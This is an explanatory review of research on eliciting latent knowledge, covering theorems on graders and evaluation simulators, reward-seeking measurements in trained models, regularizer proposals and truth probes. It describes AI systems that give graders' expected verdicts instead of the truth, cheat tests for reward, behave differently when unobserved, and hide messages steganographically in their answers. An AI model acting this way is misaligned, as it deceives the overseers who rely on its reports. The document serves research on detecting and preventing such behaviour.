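Two other limits matter more for ELK. The theorem applies only to agents that make good decisions under changes to every variable in the environment, far more than an ordinary training run would test. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, but less of it. The theorem also covers only variables that affect the score, directly or through other variables. Sunshine is covered because it affects the temperature. If the color of the sunset affects nothing the developers score, the theorem gives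 no reason to think the agent models it accurately.

Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when these conditions fail. Suppose video review checks every decision, and a referee earns a reward for each correct one. A referee who trusts the linesmen can expect to do best by repeating what they report, even though they are sometimes wrong. Similarly, when the predictor misses a theft, a correct label penalizes the direct translator for repeating the mistake. This problem is less serious if the predictor's model is accurate, because no other way of answering from the same information would do better on average.

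### A grader with predictable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues next add a grader to the diagram. In their example, an AI judges whether code is correct, and a human engineer labels the training examples. The AI scores 1 when its answer matches the engineer's best guess and 0 when it doesn't. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for an AI that always gives the grader's verdict. A human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose grader is a person, but the grader could also be a program or a person with AI assistants.

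Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI fully understands all the code it sees and is trained on 100 pieces of code. In one case, two of these contain a kind of timing bug that the engineer always misses. In the other case, the engineer labels all 100 correctly. After training, the AI judges 100 harder pieces, 30 of which contain bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch.

| | Engineer predictably wrong on 2 of 100 | Engineer right on all 100 |
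|---|---|---|
| Evaluation simulator's training score | 100 | 100 |
| Honest AI's training score | 98 | 100 |
| Evaluation simulator's true answers on the harder code | 70 | 70 |
| Honest AI's true answers on the harder code | 100 | 100 |

Theorem 5.1 covers the version with the two mistakes. If the grader makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the best guess about the grader's verdict, given what the agent observes, differs from the best guess about the truth. The score depends on matching the grader, so an agent must give the grader's verdict in these cases to get the best possible score. But a capable agent models the code accurately and believes something else, so its answer is dishonest.

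Unpredictable mistakes don't have this effect if the engineer is usually right. Suppose the engineer misses 30 percent of timing bugs, and the AI can't tell which ones. The AI's best guess is still that the engineer will catch the bug, so honesty gets the best expected score. If the engineer misses 70 percent of them, the AI scores more by calling the code correct. The 2021 argument implies a stricter standard for labels, because in that argument a human simulator gains from every mistake it can copy.

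Friedl and colleagues also assume that the grader reasons correctly and makes mistakes only because it lacks information. They call this assumption overly optimistic. A real engineer has blind spots and bad habits, and an AI could learn those too.

The claim about "every" capable agent depends on strong assumptions. The agent counts as dishonest only if it believes the right answer. The proof gets this from Theorem 4.1, which requires the agent to make good decisions under a much wider range of changes than the training set may contain. An AI that had mastered only those 100 pieces of code might never have worked out that the engineer was wrong about two of them. It would still give the wrong answers, but they could be honest mistakes.

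The theorem also assumes that training finds an agent with the best possible score. If training stops at any agent that scores 98 or more, it could end with the honest AI. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a simple case in which a stronger neural network learns from a weaker one's labels. With plenty of data, the stronger network corrected some of those labels early in training, but further training could then make it worse. Developers might therefore do better to stop before the AI has learned its grader's mistakes, if they could tell when to stop. In the code example, they can't tell from the engineer's labels, because the evaluation simulator's score on those labels keeps improving until it reaches 100.

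A failure caused by predictable mistakes is an oversight failure. The evaluation simulator scores higher than the honest AI on the training objective itself, so the more thoroughly developers optimize that objective, the more reliably they get the simulator. If they correct the two labels, both AIs score 100, and nothing in the labels favors the honest one.

### A grader that is always right in training

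The theorem for correct labels needs two more definitions. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity when two ways of scoring have the same best policies in every version of the environment used for training. If the engineer never makes a mistake in training, "match the truth" and "match the engineer" are two such ways of scoring.

Goal misgeneralization can follow. An agent does well by the intended score in training, but in a new environment it is good at getting a different score and does very badly by the intended one. For example, an AI has misgeneralized if it detects a bug, predicts that the engineer will miss it, and therefore approves the code. If it approves the faulty code because it can't follow it, it has reached the limit of its abilities instead.

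By Lemma 1, training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if two conditions hold. The first is that training may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training versions of the environment. The second is that the environment is ambiguous between the intended score and another score that differs badly from it in some version outside training. The proof takes an agent that gets the best possible unintended score in every version. Its policies in training are also the best by the intended score, so training may produce it. In the version where the two scores diverge, it does very badly by the intended score.

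Theorem 5.2 applies this to graders by comparing a score that rewards true answers with one that rewards answers matching the grader's. If the grader is always right in training but wrong in some other environment, the two scores have the same best policies in training but different ones in that environment. Training that does not favor one capable agent over another may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

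This generalizes the argument about the vault. As with unlimited assisted science, a grader who was right in every possible environment would solve the problem through oversight alone. If the grader is sometimes wrong, developers need training that isn't indifferent, and if training then fails to favor the honest AI, that is a generalization failure. Better labels can make failure possible (Theorem 5.2) rather than guaranteed (Theorem 5.1), but they can't ensure success unless the grader is right everywhere that matters.

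Friedl and colleagues support the generalization view by comparing ELK to auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Economists have designed many other arrangements that reward people for revealing private information. But the auction only gives bidders this incentive if the auctioneer hands over the object each time. A solution to ELK has to produce an AI that answers honestly even when nobody rewards it for a particular answer, so the right incentive on questions people can check is not enough.

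*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which studies a remedy for goal misgeneralization in other settings, shows why the unchecked questions are difficult. It uses the example of a mouse looking for cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in a thousand, and training accepts any policy whose average score is within a thousandth of the best. A mouse that always goes to the corner can then pass. The paper proves that ordinary training allows this failure when mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough.

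Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train against an adversary that looks for mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy that comes close to the best result against an ideal adversary also does so in any later mix of the same mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind misgeneralized less often than ordinary training but still sometimes failed.

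The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the revealing mazes, but ELK has no reliable reward in the comparable cases. If the engineer supplies the rewards, an honest AI scores below the maximum only when the engineer misses a bug. An adversary searching for the AI's worst results would therefore find more and more of these missed bugs, and training on them would push the AI toward approving faulty code.

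### Shared variables and visible behavior

The theorems assume that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them, so they don't cover ontology mismatch. When a question refers to something the AI's model doesn't represent, it isn't even obvious what an honest answer would be.

That assumption weakens Theorem 4.1, because a capable AI with unfamiliar concepts might have no variable that corresponds to the question. But it makes the impossibility result more striking, because correct training labels don't guarantee an honest AI even when the AI uses human concepts and translation is trivial. Solving the translation problem would therefore not solve the separate problem of choosing between an honest agent and an evaluation simulator.

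The paper also assumes that feedback depends only on what the AI does. More extensive testing of the finished AI doesn't remove this limit if the tests also examine only behavior. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied agents whose behavior depends on an internal model of the world. They derived bounds on what such an agent might do in a new environment, and behavioral data alone can't support a more precise prediction.

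*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a similar result about evaluation. If an AI's behavior can depend on signs that it is being evaluated, the results of a finite set of tests may fit several explanations of that behavior, including one in which the AI acts differently outside the tests.

Feedback that depended on the AI's internals could give an evaluation simulator and an honest AI different scores even when they gave identical answers. Developers would first have to know which internal pattern represents the state of the code and which represents the engineer's likely verdict.

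### From "may" to "will"

Theorem 5.2 concludes that training may produce an evaluation simulator, which is a much weaker claim than that it will. The paper's appendix defines a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. The theorem is therefore about what developers can guarantee and gives no probabilities. It would still hold if training produced an honest AI 999 times in 1,000, as long as the developers didn't know this.

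The paper's abstract can be read as claiming a stronger result, because it rules out certainty for any training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on behavior, without mentioning indifference. But a method can score only behavior and still have an inductive bias toward one kind of agent. If developers could show that their method always favored the honest agent, the theorem would not apply to it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their theorem for ordinary training has the same limit, and that it describes when misgeneralization is possible without modeling inductive bias.

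Real training does favor some agents over others, and it can favor the wrong one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They wanted to know whether a model was following its grader or its developers, which is impossible to see when both favor the same behavior. So they trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

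Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

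In tests of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader on average. The models' sensitivity changed much less over the run when the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, such as users and developers. This suggests that the late version had not just become more responsive to anything it read about people's preferences.

The o3 result doesn't show what happens with perfect labels, since grading mistakes may have contributed to the change. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned in training to cheat on tests for reward, which is closer to the case of the engineer's two mistakes. On average, the original model shifted 33 percentage points toward whatever the grader supposedly preferred, and the version that had learned to cheat shifted 86.

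*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, reports an experiment in which training on perfectly labeled outcomes still made a model more likely to cheat for reward, even on new tasks from the same distribution. They used a form of context distillation, in which a model learns from answers produced under a different prompt. Half of the reasoning that came with the answers mentioned test cases, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. The labels confirmed that the answers were right, but the model could also learn from the reasoning behind them.

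That experiment deliberately introduced the unwanted tendency, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training with correct labels would do the same. The frequency may depend on the mix of training tasks. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If that holds for real models, adding more kinds of tasks could make an evaluation simulator more likely, even if every new label is correct.

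## Whether training can be made to favor the direct translator

Even if the labels can't separate the two reporters, a training objective can depend on more than the labels. In the later rounds of their builder-breaker game, Christiano and colleagues looked for a regularizer, a term that penalizes some property of the reporter other than its wrong answers. For a reporter *r*, the objective becomes:

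loss(*r*) = *E*(*r*) + *λR*(*r*)

*E*(*r*) is the share of labeled questions the reporter gets wrong, *R*(*r*) is the penalty, and *λ* is a positive weight on the penalty. When the human simulator and the direct translator both answer every training question correctly, *E* is zero for both, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower loss, even if *λ* is tiny.

If the penalty's weight, *λ*, is too large, training favors a different wrong reporter, one that always answers "yes". Suppose a thief takes the diamond in full view on 1 percent of the training nights, and the penalty is 3 for the human simulator, 2 for the direct translator and 0 for the reporter that always answers "yes". Always answering "yes" gives a loss of 0.01, so the direct translator has a lower loss only if *λ* is below 0.005. Now suppose that 0.1 percent of the labels say "yes" after an undetectable theft. The human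 simulator copies those mistakes, so *λ* also has to be above 0.001 for the direct translator to beat it. If more than about a third of a percent of the labels are wrong in this way, no value of *λ* gives the direct translator the lowest loss of the three.

Christiano and colleagues also require a system trained with the penalty to run about as fast as the original and predict about as well.

### Simple reporters and fast reporters

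One way to make training favor the direct translator might be to penalize complexity. A human simulator has to contain a person's model of the world and how that person draws conclusions from a video. A direct translator only has to match the predictor's concepts to the person's, which seems to take a shorter description.

The counterexample is a predictor so large that the direct translator takes longer to describe than the human simulator, as in the Game of Life example. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human simulator takes a million bits to describe and a direct translator takes 10 bits for each of the predictor's concepts. A complexity penalty would favor the direct translator at 50,000 concepts, where it takes half a million bits, but the human simulator at 500,000, where the direct translator takes five million. The penalty might therefore work on every model researchers test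 and fail on the next, larger one.

Penalizing computation time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened before anyone asks a question, so the direct translator only has to look up the result. The human simulator has to start again from the video and reproduce the reasoning of someone watching it, which takes more computation.

The predictor's size is also a problem, because finding the diamond in a larger predictor's model may take more computation, while simulating a person's reasoning need not. The builder could respond by making the labelers harder to simulate. Suppose translation takes 100 units of computation and simulating a labeler's quick glance at the video takes 20. If the labelers instead spend a day on each video with AI assistants, simulating all their work might take 2,000 units, far more than direct translation. But a bad reporter could use 60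 units to translate the predictor's conclusions wherever the labelers would have reached them too, and another 20 to imitate the labelers' blind spots, for a total of 80, which is still less than the direct translator needs.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless thought that penalizing computation time gave direct translation a meaningful advantage. A reporter that takes the shortcut contains much of a direct translator, and they suggested that developers might be able to extract that part with imitative generalization, which trains a reference manual for people to use.

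### Where the reporter looks

Developers could try to favor the direct translator by penalizing a reporter for depending on variables that the predictor computes late. The human simulator depends on the picture, which the predictor computes last. The predictor's conclusions about the room, which the direct translator uses, usually come earlier.

This fails if a thief tampers with the camera before the diamond's fate is settled. Suppose a thief replaces the camera feed with a recording at nine o'clock, and at ten either takes the diamond or gives up. Events up to nine determine what the owner will see and believe, but the diamond's fate depends on what happens at ten. The human simulator can therefore use earlier variables than the direct translator on this night, so the penalty favors the simulator. A reporter that chooses which variables to use in each case could translate directly on ordinary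 nights and simulate a person on this one.

Several entrants in the 2022 contest for new ideas proposed related penalties, such as one on the number of variables a reporter uses. The Alignment Research Center responded with almost the same counterexample, since a reporter may need fewer variables to predict what a person will believe than to determine what is true.

Developers could instead make the reporter use the same small set of variables every time. But a predictor might keep a list of claims about the world and store each new one in the next free slot. The position of "the diamond is gone" would then depend on how many other claims came before it, so no fixed set of slots would reliably contain the answer.

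### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A human simulator uses only the video and the actions, so it would work just as well with a different predictor. A direct translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world. Developers could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors. They would draw other predictors at random and find the share *f* with which the reporter still gives consistent answers. If *C*(*r*) is the number of bits needed to describe the reporter, the penalty could be:

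*R*(*r*) = *C*(*r*) + log₂ *f*(*r*)

The logarithm expresses *f* in bits, so that it can offset complexity. A reporter that works with every predictor has *f* = 1, and log₂ 1 is 0, so its penalty equals its complexity. A reporter that works with one predictor in 2^12,000 has 12,000 bits subtracted from its complexity. Without the logarithm, the *f* term could differ by at most 1 between two reporters, which is negligible next to thousands of bits of complexity.

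The table uses Christiano's made-up figures for the complexity of the two reporters, with equally made-up values of *f*.

| Reporter | Complexity in bits | log₂ *f* | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Direct translator | 10,000 | −12,000 | −2,000 |
| Human simulator with a test | 1,050 | −12,000 | −10,950 |

The logarithmic term makes the direct translator beat the ordinary human simulator, even though the translator is ten times as complex. The breaker responds with the reporter in the bottom row. This reporter first tests whether the predictor works as expected, perhaps by checking that its forecasts are accurate. It simulates a person if the predictor passes and gives inconsistent answers if the predictor fails. Almost every predictor drawn at random would fail, so this reporter also has a tiny *f*, and the test adds only a few bits to its description.

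Two contest entries tried to close this loophole by also penalizing any reporter that someone could easily modify to work with many predictors. But scrambling a human simulator's code could make it as hard to modify as to rewrite from scratch. The scrambled simulator would then pass this check too, and might still be simpler than a direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues saw significant promise in this kind of penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they thought was the typical case. They hoped to combine it with other ways of using a reporter's answers to compress the predictor, that is, to describe it in fewer bits. If a reporter has found real structure in the predictor, its answers should help compress it.

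### Two plans for one evening

A human simulator is only as consistent as the person it imitates, and people can reach inconsistent conclusions when they see different evidence on different occasions. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing answers that are inconsistent across inputs.

Suppose someone has secretly replaced the diamond with a glass copy before midnight, and developers give the predictor two plans that both start at midnight. In the first plan the vault drops the stone and it shatters, and in the second nothing touches it. The developers then ask whether the stone was real at midnight. The human simulator answers "no" for the first plan and "yes" for the second, even though nothing the vault does after midnight can change what was on the pedestal at midnight. If the predictor has inferred that the stone is glass, the direct translator answers "no" both times.

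A bad reporter could pass this check by simulating someone who had watched both videos. That person would know about the glass, so the reporter's answers about it would become honest. The reporter would still fail to report any theft that left no sign in either video.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. People usually need something more to choose between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. Cheating might also take little computation. What counts as consistent depends mostly on the person's model of the world, so appearing consistent need not get harder as the predictor grows, while translating does. But they considered this argument far from conclusive, and thought some consistency check might well give direct translation a large computational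 advantage.

The report also raised the possibility of looking at *why* a reporter's answers agree. A direct translator's answers agree because they all describe the same world, while a human simulator's agree because they come from the same person's way of reasoning or because the reporter adjusted them to pass the check. To penalize only the second kind of agreement, developers would need a precise account of what a reason is, and Christiano and colleagues expected this to raise old philosophical problems. A similar difficulty arose in ARC's later work on mechanistic anomaly detection.

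None of these penalties worked in the worst case, but working on them made the researchers more hopeful. At first they had thought the main problem was finding any loss function that preferred the direct translator. Several of the penalties seemed to do so against the simplest version of the counterexample, and the researchers were no longer sure that they faced a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. Christiano put the chance of major progress within a year that would change how the problem looked overall at 25 percent.

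### What the contest added

The contest, held in January and February 2022, introduced these ideas to many more people. To win a prize of $5,000 to $20,000, an entry had to get past every counterexample that the Alignment Research Center had published. Honorable mentions of $1,000 each went to entries that had interesting ideas but fell short of that standard. The Center then published counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

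One family of contest entries would reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. The reasoning starts from two nights with the same video, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator has to give the same answers on both nights, while a direct translator can tell them apart.

A bad reporter can pass by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a number from which a program generates random-looking choices. Suppose the owner watches the video and thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hidden theft, and a 10 percent chance that the thief was left-handed if there was one. The reporter uses the seed to pick one version of the night's events according to those probabilities. For one state in 10,000 it answers that the diamond is gone, and for a tenth of those it adds that the thief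 was left-handed. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but are unrelated to what the predictor has inferred.

About half of the winning entries belonged to a more demanding family of proposals, which reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. The second AI might use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal activations, forecast what the cameras will show, or defend the sensors. Random answers would help little if the second AI had limited computing power. The direct translator's answers should help because they convey some of what the predictor knows in a simple form.

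A reporter can use the wording of an answer to carry information unrelated to its meaning, which is called steganography. If a reporter has ten ways to word each answer, six answers can transmit any of a million messages. Developers could prevent this by allowing only "yes" and "no", and could check the answers for consistency to stop the reporter from inventing each one separately.

The Center's harder counterexample uses facts that the video doesn't settle. Unless developers rule out irrelevant questions, a reporter could encode a message in its answers about the far side of the moon, because nothing the owner sees would contradict them. Questions about the vault also leave the reporter some freedom in how to answer, especially when the owner thinks tampering is possible. Even its answer to "Did someone tamper with the camera?" could carry part of the message. The Center wasn't sure that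 a reporter could do this with a realistic amount of computation, and counted it as an extra pessimistic assumption. That is why it gave prizes to these entries but not to those that random answers could defeat.

Two winning entries proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version would keep enough information to answer many questions but not enough to reconstruct the video, so the reporter could no longer work out what a viewer would believe. In the counterexample, the human simulator is in the compressor instead. A compressor with a model of which possible nights a person considers likely can give those nights short codes and discard whatever means nothing to people. This might be the most compact scheme, but it reproduces the person's mistakes. It might also take far too much computation, and the Center expected that in practice the best compressor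 would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

Sam Marks won another prize for requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly as the predictor's state changes. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond, working faster at each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator abruptly switches from "gone" to "safe" on that attempt, although almost nothing about the theft has changed. Christiano had considered a version of this idea in 2021 but could not say which of the predictor's states count as close together. The Center's counterexample illustrates this difficulty with a predictor that stores its model of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes what it describes, so a direct translator's answers should change abruptly too.

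Abram Demski won a prize for proposing that developers use the reporter to run experiments on the predictor. They would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turned the reporter's answer from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone", then rerun the later parts of the computation and ask more questions. If the reporter is a direct translator, the change should remove the diamond from the predictor's model of the room, so the predicted weight on the pedestal should fall too. A human simulator might change its answer when only the picture was altered, and the predicted weight would then stay the same.

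Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating from the predictor. If so, even if developers add many requirements to the objective, some modified human simulator will still meet them while being simpler and faster than the direct translator. The assumption is plausible for a predictor whose model of the world is vastly larger than a person's. It may be false for current models, in which case even a simple penalty on complexity or computation time could be enough to favor the direct translator.

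### Which strategies spread in training

All these penalties are meant to add a bias to training. Training also has biases that nobody chose, and researchers have begun to model how they arise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait might be a habit of reasoning, such as thinking about what the grader wants. The researchers aim to measure these pressures so that developers can act on the cause of a bad trait, and they tested the framework on several training pipelines and models.

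A simpler formula shows how selection of this kind works. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. If a trait stays the same when it is passed on, the change in its average level is:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for attempts that show the trait and 0 for the others, *w* is the reward, and *w̄* is the average reward. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 percent of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time and the rest succeed 50 percent of the time, so the average reward is 0.52. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 0.016. Dividing by 0.52 gives about 0.03, so if training reproduces attempts in proportion to their reward, the trait's share rises from 20 to about 23 percent. After ten such rounds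 it would be about 61 percent. The trait spreads because it is correlated with success, even though nobody rewarded it directly.

When two reporters answer every training question correctly, the covariance is zero, so this kind of selection doesn't favor either of them. But earlier in training both make mistakes, and the one that gives more correct answers at that stage can take over before the other becomes as accurate. Training may therefore be much more likely to produce one reporter than the other, even if both would eventually answer every training question correctly.

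The framework of van der Weij and colleagues predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose developers have 10,000 practice attempts to use. If they use them all on one task, a trick that works only on that task gets 10,000 attempts' worth of practice. If they spread them evenly over 100 tasks, a trick that works on only one task gets at most 100, while a strategy that carries over fully between tasks can still get all 10,000.

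The toy model in *Physics of RL* contains a similar mechanism. On each attempt, the simulated model either reasons about reward or relies on a skill specific to that environment, and each approach improves with use. In a single environment, reasoning about reward takes over if it starts out more successful and the specific skill doesn't improve too quickly. It can also take over if the two start out equally successful but it improves much faster. Adding environments strengthens whatever carries over between them, so seeking reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. The toy model makes some unrealistic assumptions, such as that getting better at one approach never helps with the other, and *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details too seriously.

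The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during the training of o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce that result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on rewards that a program can check. The effect did not appear. The pressure toward reward-seeking may depend on details that differ between the two training runs.

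More varied training questions should discourage only narrow tricks, such as judging every stone by its sparkle. They should not favor the human simulator over the direct translator, since each applies one function to every question. The human simulator resembles a reward seeker in giving whatever answer scores well, but seeking reward is only one strategy that works across environments. As one reader pointed out in a comment on *Physics of RL*, arithmetic works across them too.

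Whether training on a mixture of topics favors the direct translator depends on whether it learns faster from that mixture than the human simulator does. If the direct translator has to learn a new correspondence for each of the predictor's concepts, practice with questions about locks won't help it much with questions about diamonds, and variety will favor the human simulator. If the predictor already connects its concepts to ordinary words, what the direct translator learns on one topic might carry over to others as well as what the human simulator learns.

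A human simulator need not be a reward-seeker, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as a model that actively reasons about what would get a high reward and acts on its conclusions. It could simply be a function from videos to answers. On the night of an undetectable theft, a reward-seeking reporter that expected the owner to grade its answer would give the same "yes" as a human simulator. The two could give different answers when grading is unlikely. Meinke warns that competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight and badly once they predict that the graders are absent or flawed. A human simulator's answers don't depend on whether it expects to be graded, so its answers about an ordinary night would remain correct whether or not anyone was going to check them.

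*Physics of RL* proposes testing its predictions on small language models in which researchers can measure how well each skill carries over. Researchers could similarly train reporters on one, ten or a hundred kinds of question, using the same total computation for each reporter, and then grade them on thefts that had fooled the labelers.

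## Whether truth probes carry over from easy cases to hard ones

Researchers have already run tests of this kind on probes, which are very simple reporters. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activations. It is much too simple to compute on its own what a person would believe. If a probe's outputs on new cases match human belief instead of the truth, the model must already have represented something close to that belief, and training must have fitted the probe to that representation.

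### How a linear probe works

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token at each one. To train a probe, researchers run the model on statements they have labeled true or false. They record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. Then they fit a weight to each number. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this formula:

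*p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*))

Here *h* is the list of activations for one statement, *μ* is the average of these lists over the training statements, and *w* is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ turns the total into a probability, *p*. Training adjusts *w* until *p* is high for true statements and low for false ones, and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because it is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

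Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one, so reversing the sign of the scores would rank them perfectly. AUROC measures only the ranking, so classifying statements as true or false still requires a cutoff, and one that works on easy questions may not work on hard ones.

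### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction without any labels, so that people's mistakes could not get into the training data. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements. "Are cats mammals?" becomes *x*⁺, which answers "Yes", and *x*⁻, which answers "No". Exactly one of them is true, so the probabilities a truth probe gives them should add up to 1. To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, the researchers first subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". They then look for the probe with the lowest average of:

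loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term penalizes inconsistency. The second penalizes hedging, since otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of statements is true, so Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling was more accurate.

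CCS answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers, adjusted to remove a bias toward one option, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS stayed above 80 percent on the same model. The activations therefore still contained information about the right answer in cases where the model's output was wrong.

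The weakness is that many features besides truth are consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could set *p*(*x*⁺) to 1 and *p*(*x*⁻) to 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and reverse them for the rest. Both terms of the loss would then be zero.

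The theorem shows only that such probes exist, and a linear probe might be unable to express most of them. So Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on movie reviews, adding "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Many of the CCS probes detected which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion. In another, the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer about companies, although they differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

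Farquhar and colleagues caution that, in the version with Alice's explicit opinion, a probe could have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched. But they expect capable models to represent what various people believe, because that helps to predict text, and a person's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth. Adding more consistency checks would therefore not eliminate a direction that tracks human belief, just as it doesn't eliminate the human simulator.

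Questions that no person can answer, such as one about an unexplored planet, could help distinguish a direction for truth from a direction for human belief, which should give about 50 percent on them. This test fails for the undetectable theft, because the viewer of the video is confidently wrong about the diamond rather than unsure.

A probe trained with labels did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. When the presence of the word "banana" in a prompt is unrelated to the truth, a few correct labels are enough to rule out a probe that tracks the word instead. The remaining question is how well a labeled probe works on cases unlike the ones people labeled.

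### Alice, Bob and the hardest questions

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models fine-tuned to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" did. For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Fine-tuning each of 8 base models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 of these "quirky" models.

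They also ranked the questions in each dataset by difficulty, for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum. The easiest quarter counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. The main test then went as follows:

1. Train a probe on the model's activations for easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, using correct labels.
2. Apply it, without further training, to hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt, where the model's own output follows Bob's rule.
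3. Compare its ranking with the correct answers.

The researchers compared the scores with a floor and a ceiling. The floor was an AUROC of 0.53, from probes trained on Bob's labels, and the ceiling was 0.87, from probes trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the questions were no harder than those in training and only the name changed, the best method recovered 89 percent.

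For every easy question with Alice's name, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe trained on these questions could learn to predict either one. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the output. The middle-layer results are good evidence that a probe can detect something other than what the model is about to output.

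A developer without correct labels for Bob's questions needs another way to choose the layer. Mallen and colleagues took the earliest layer whose margin over chance on the training distribution was at least 95 percent of the best layer's. If the best layer scored 0.90 there, the rule would pick the first to reach 0.88. The rule worked well on average, so a choice made entirely on easy cases helped on hard ones.

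CCS did worse, recovering 54 percent of the gap when applied to Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15 percent when given all the data, even though a method that needs no labels should have benefited from seeing the hard questions as well.

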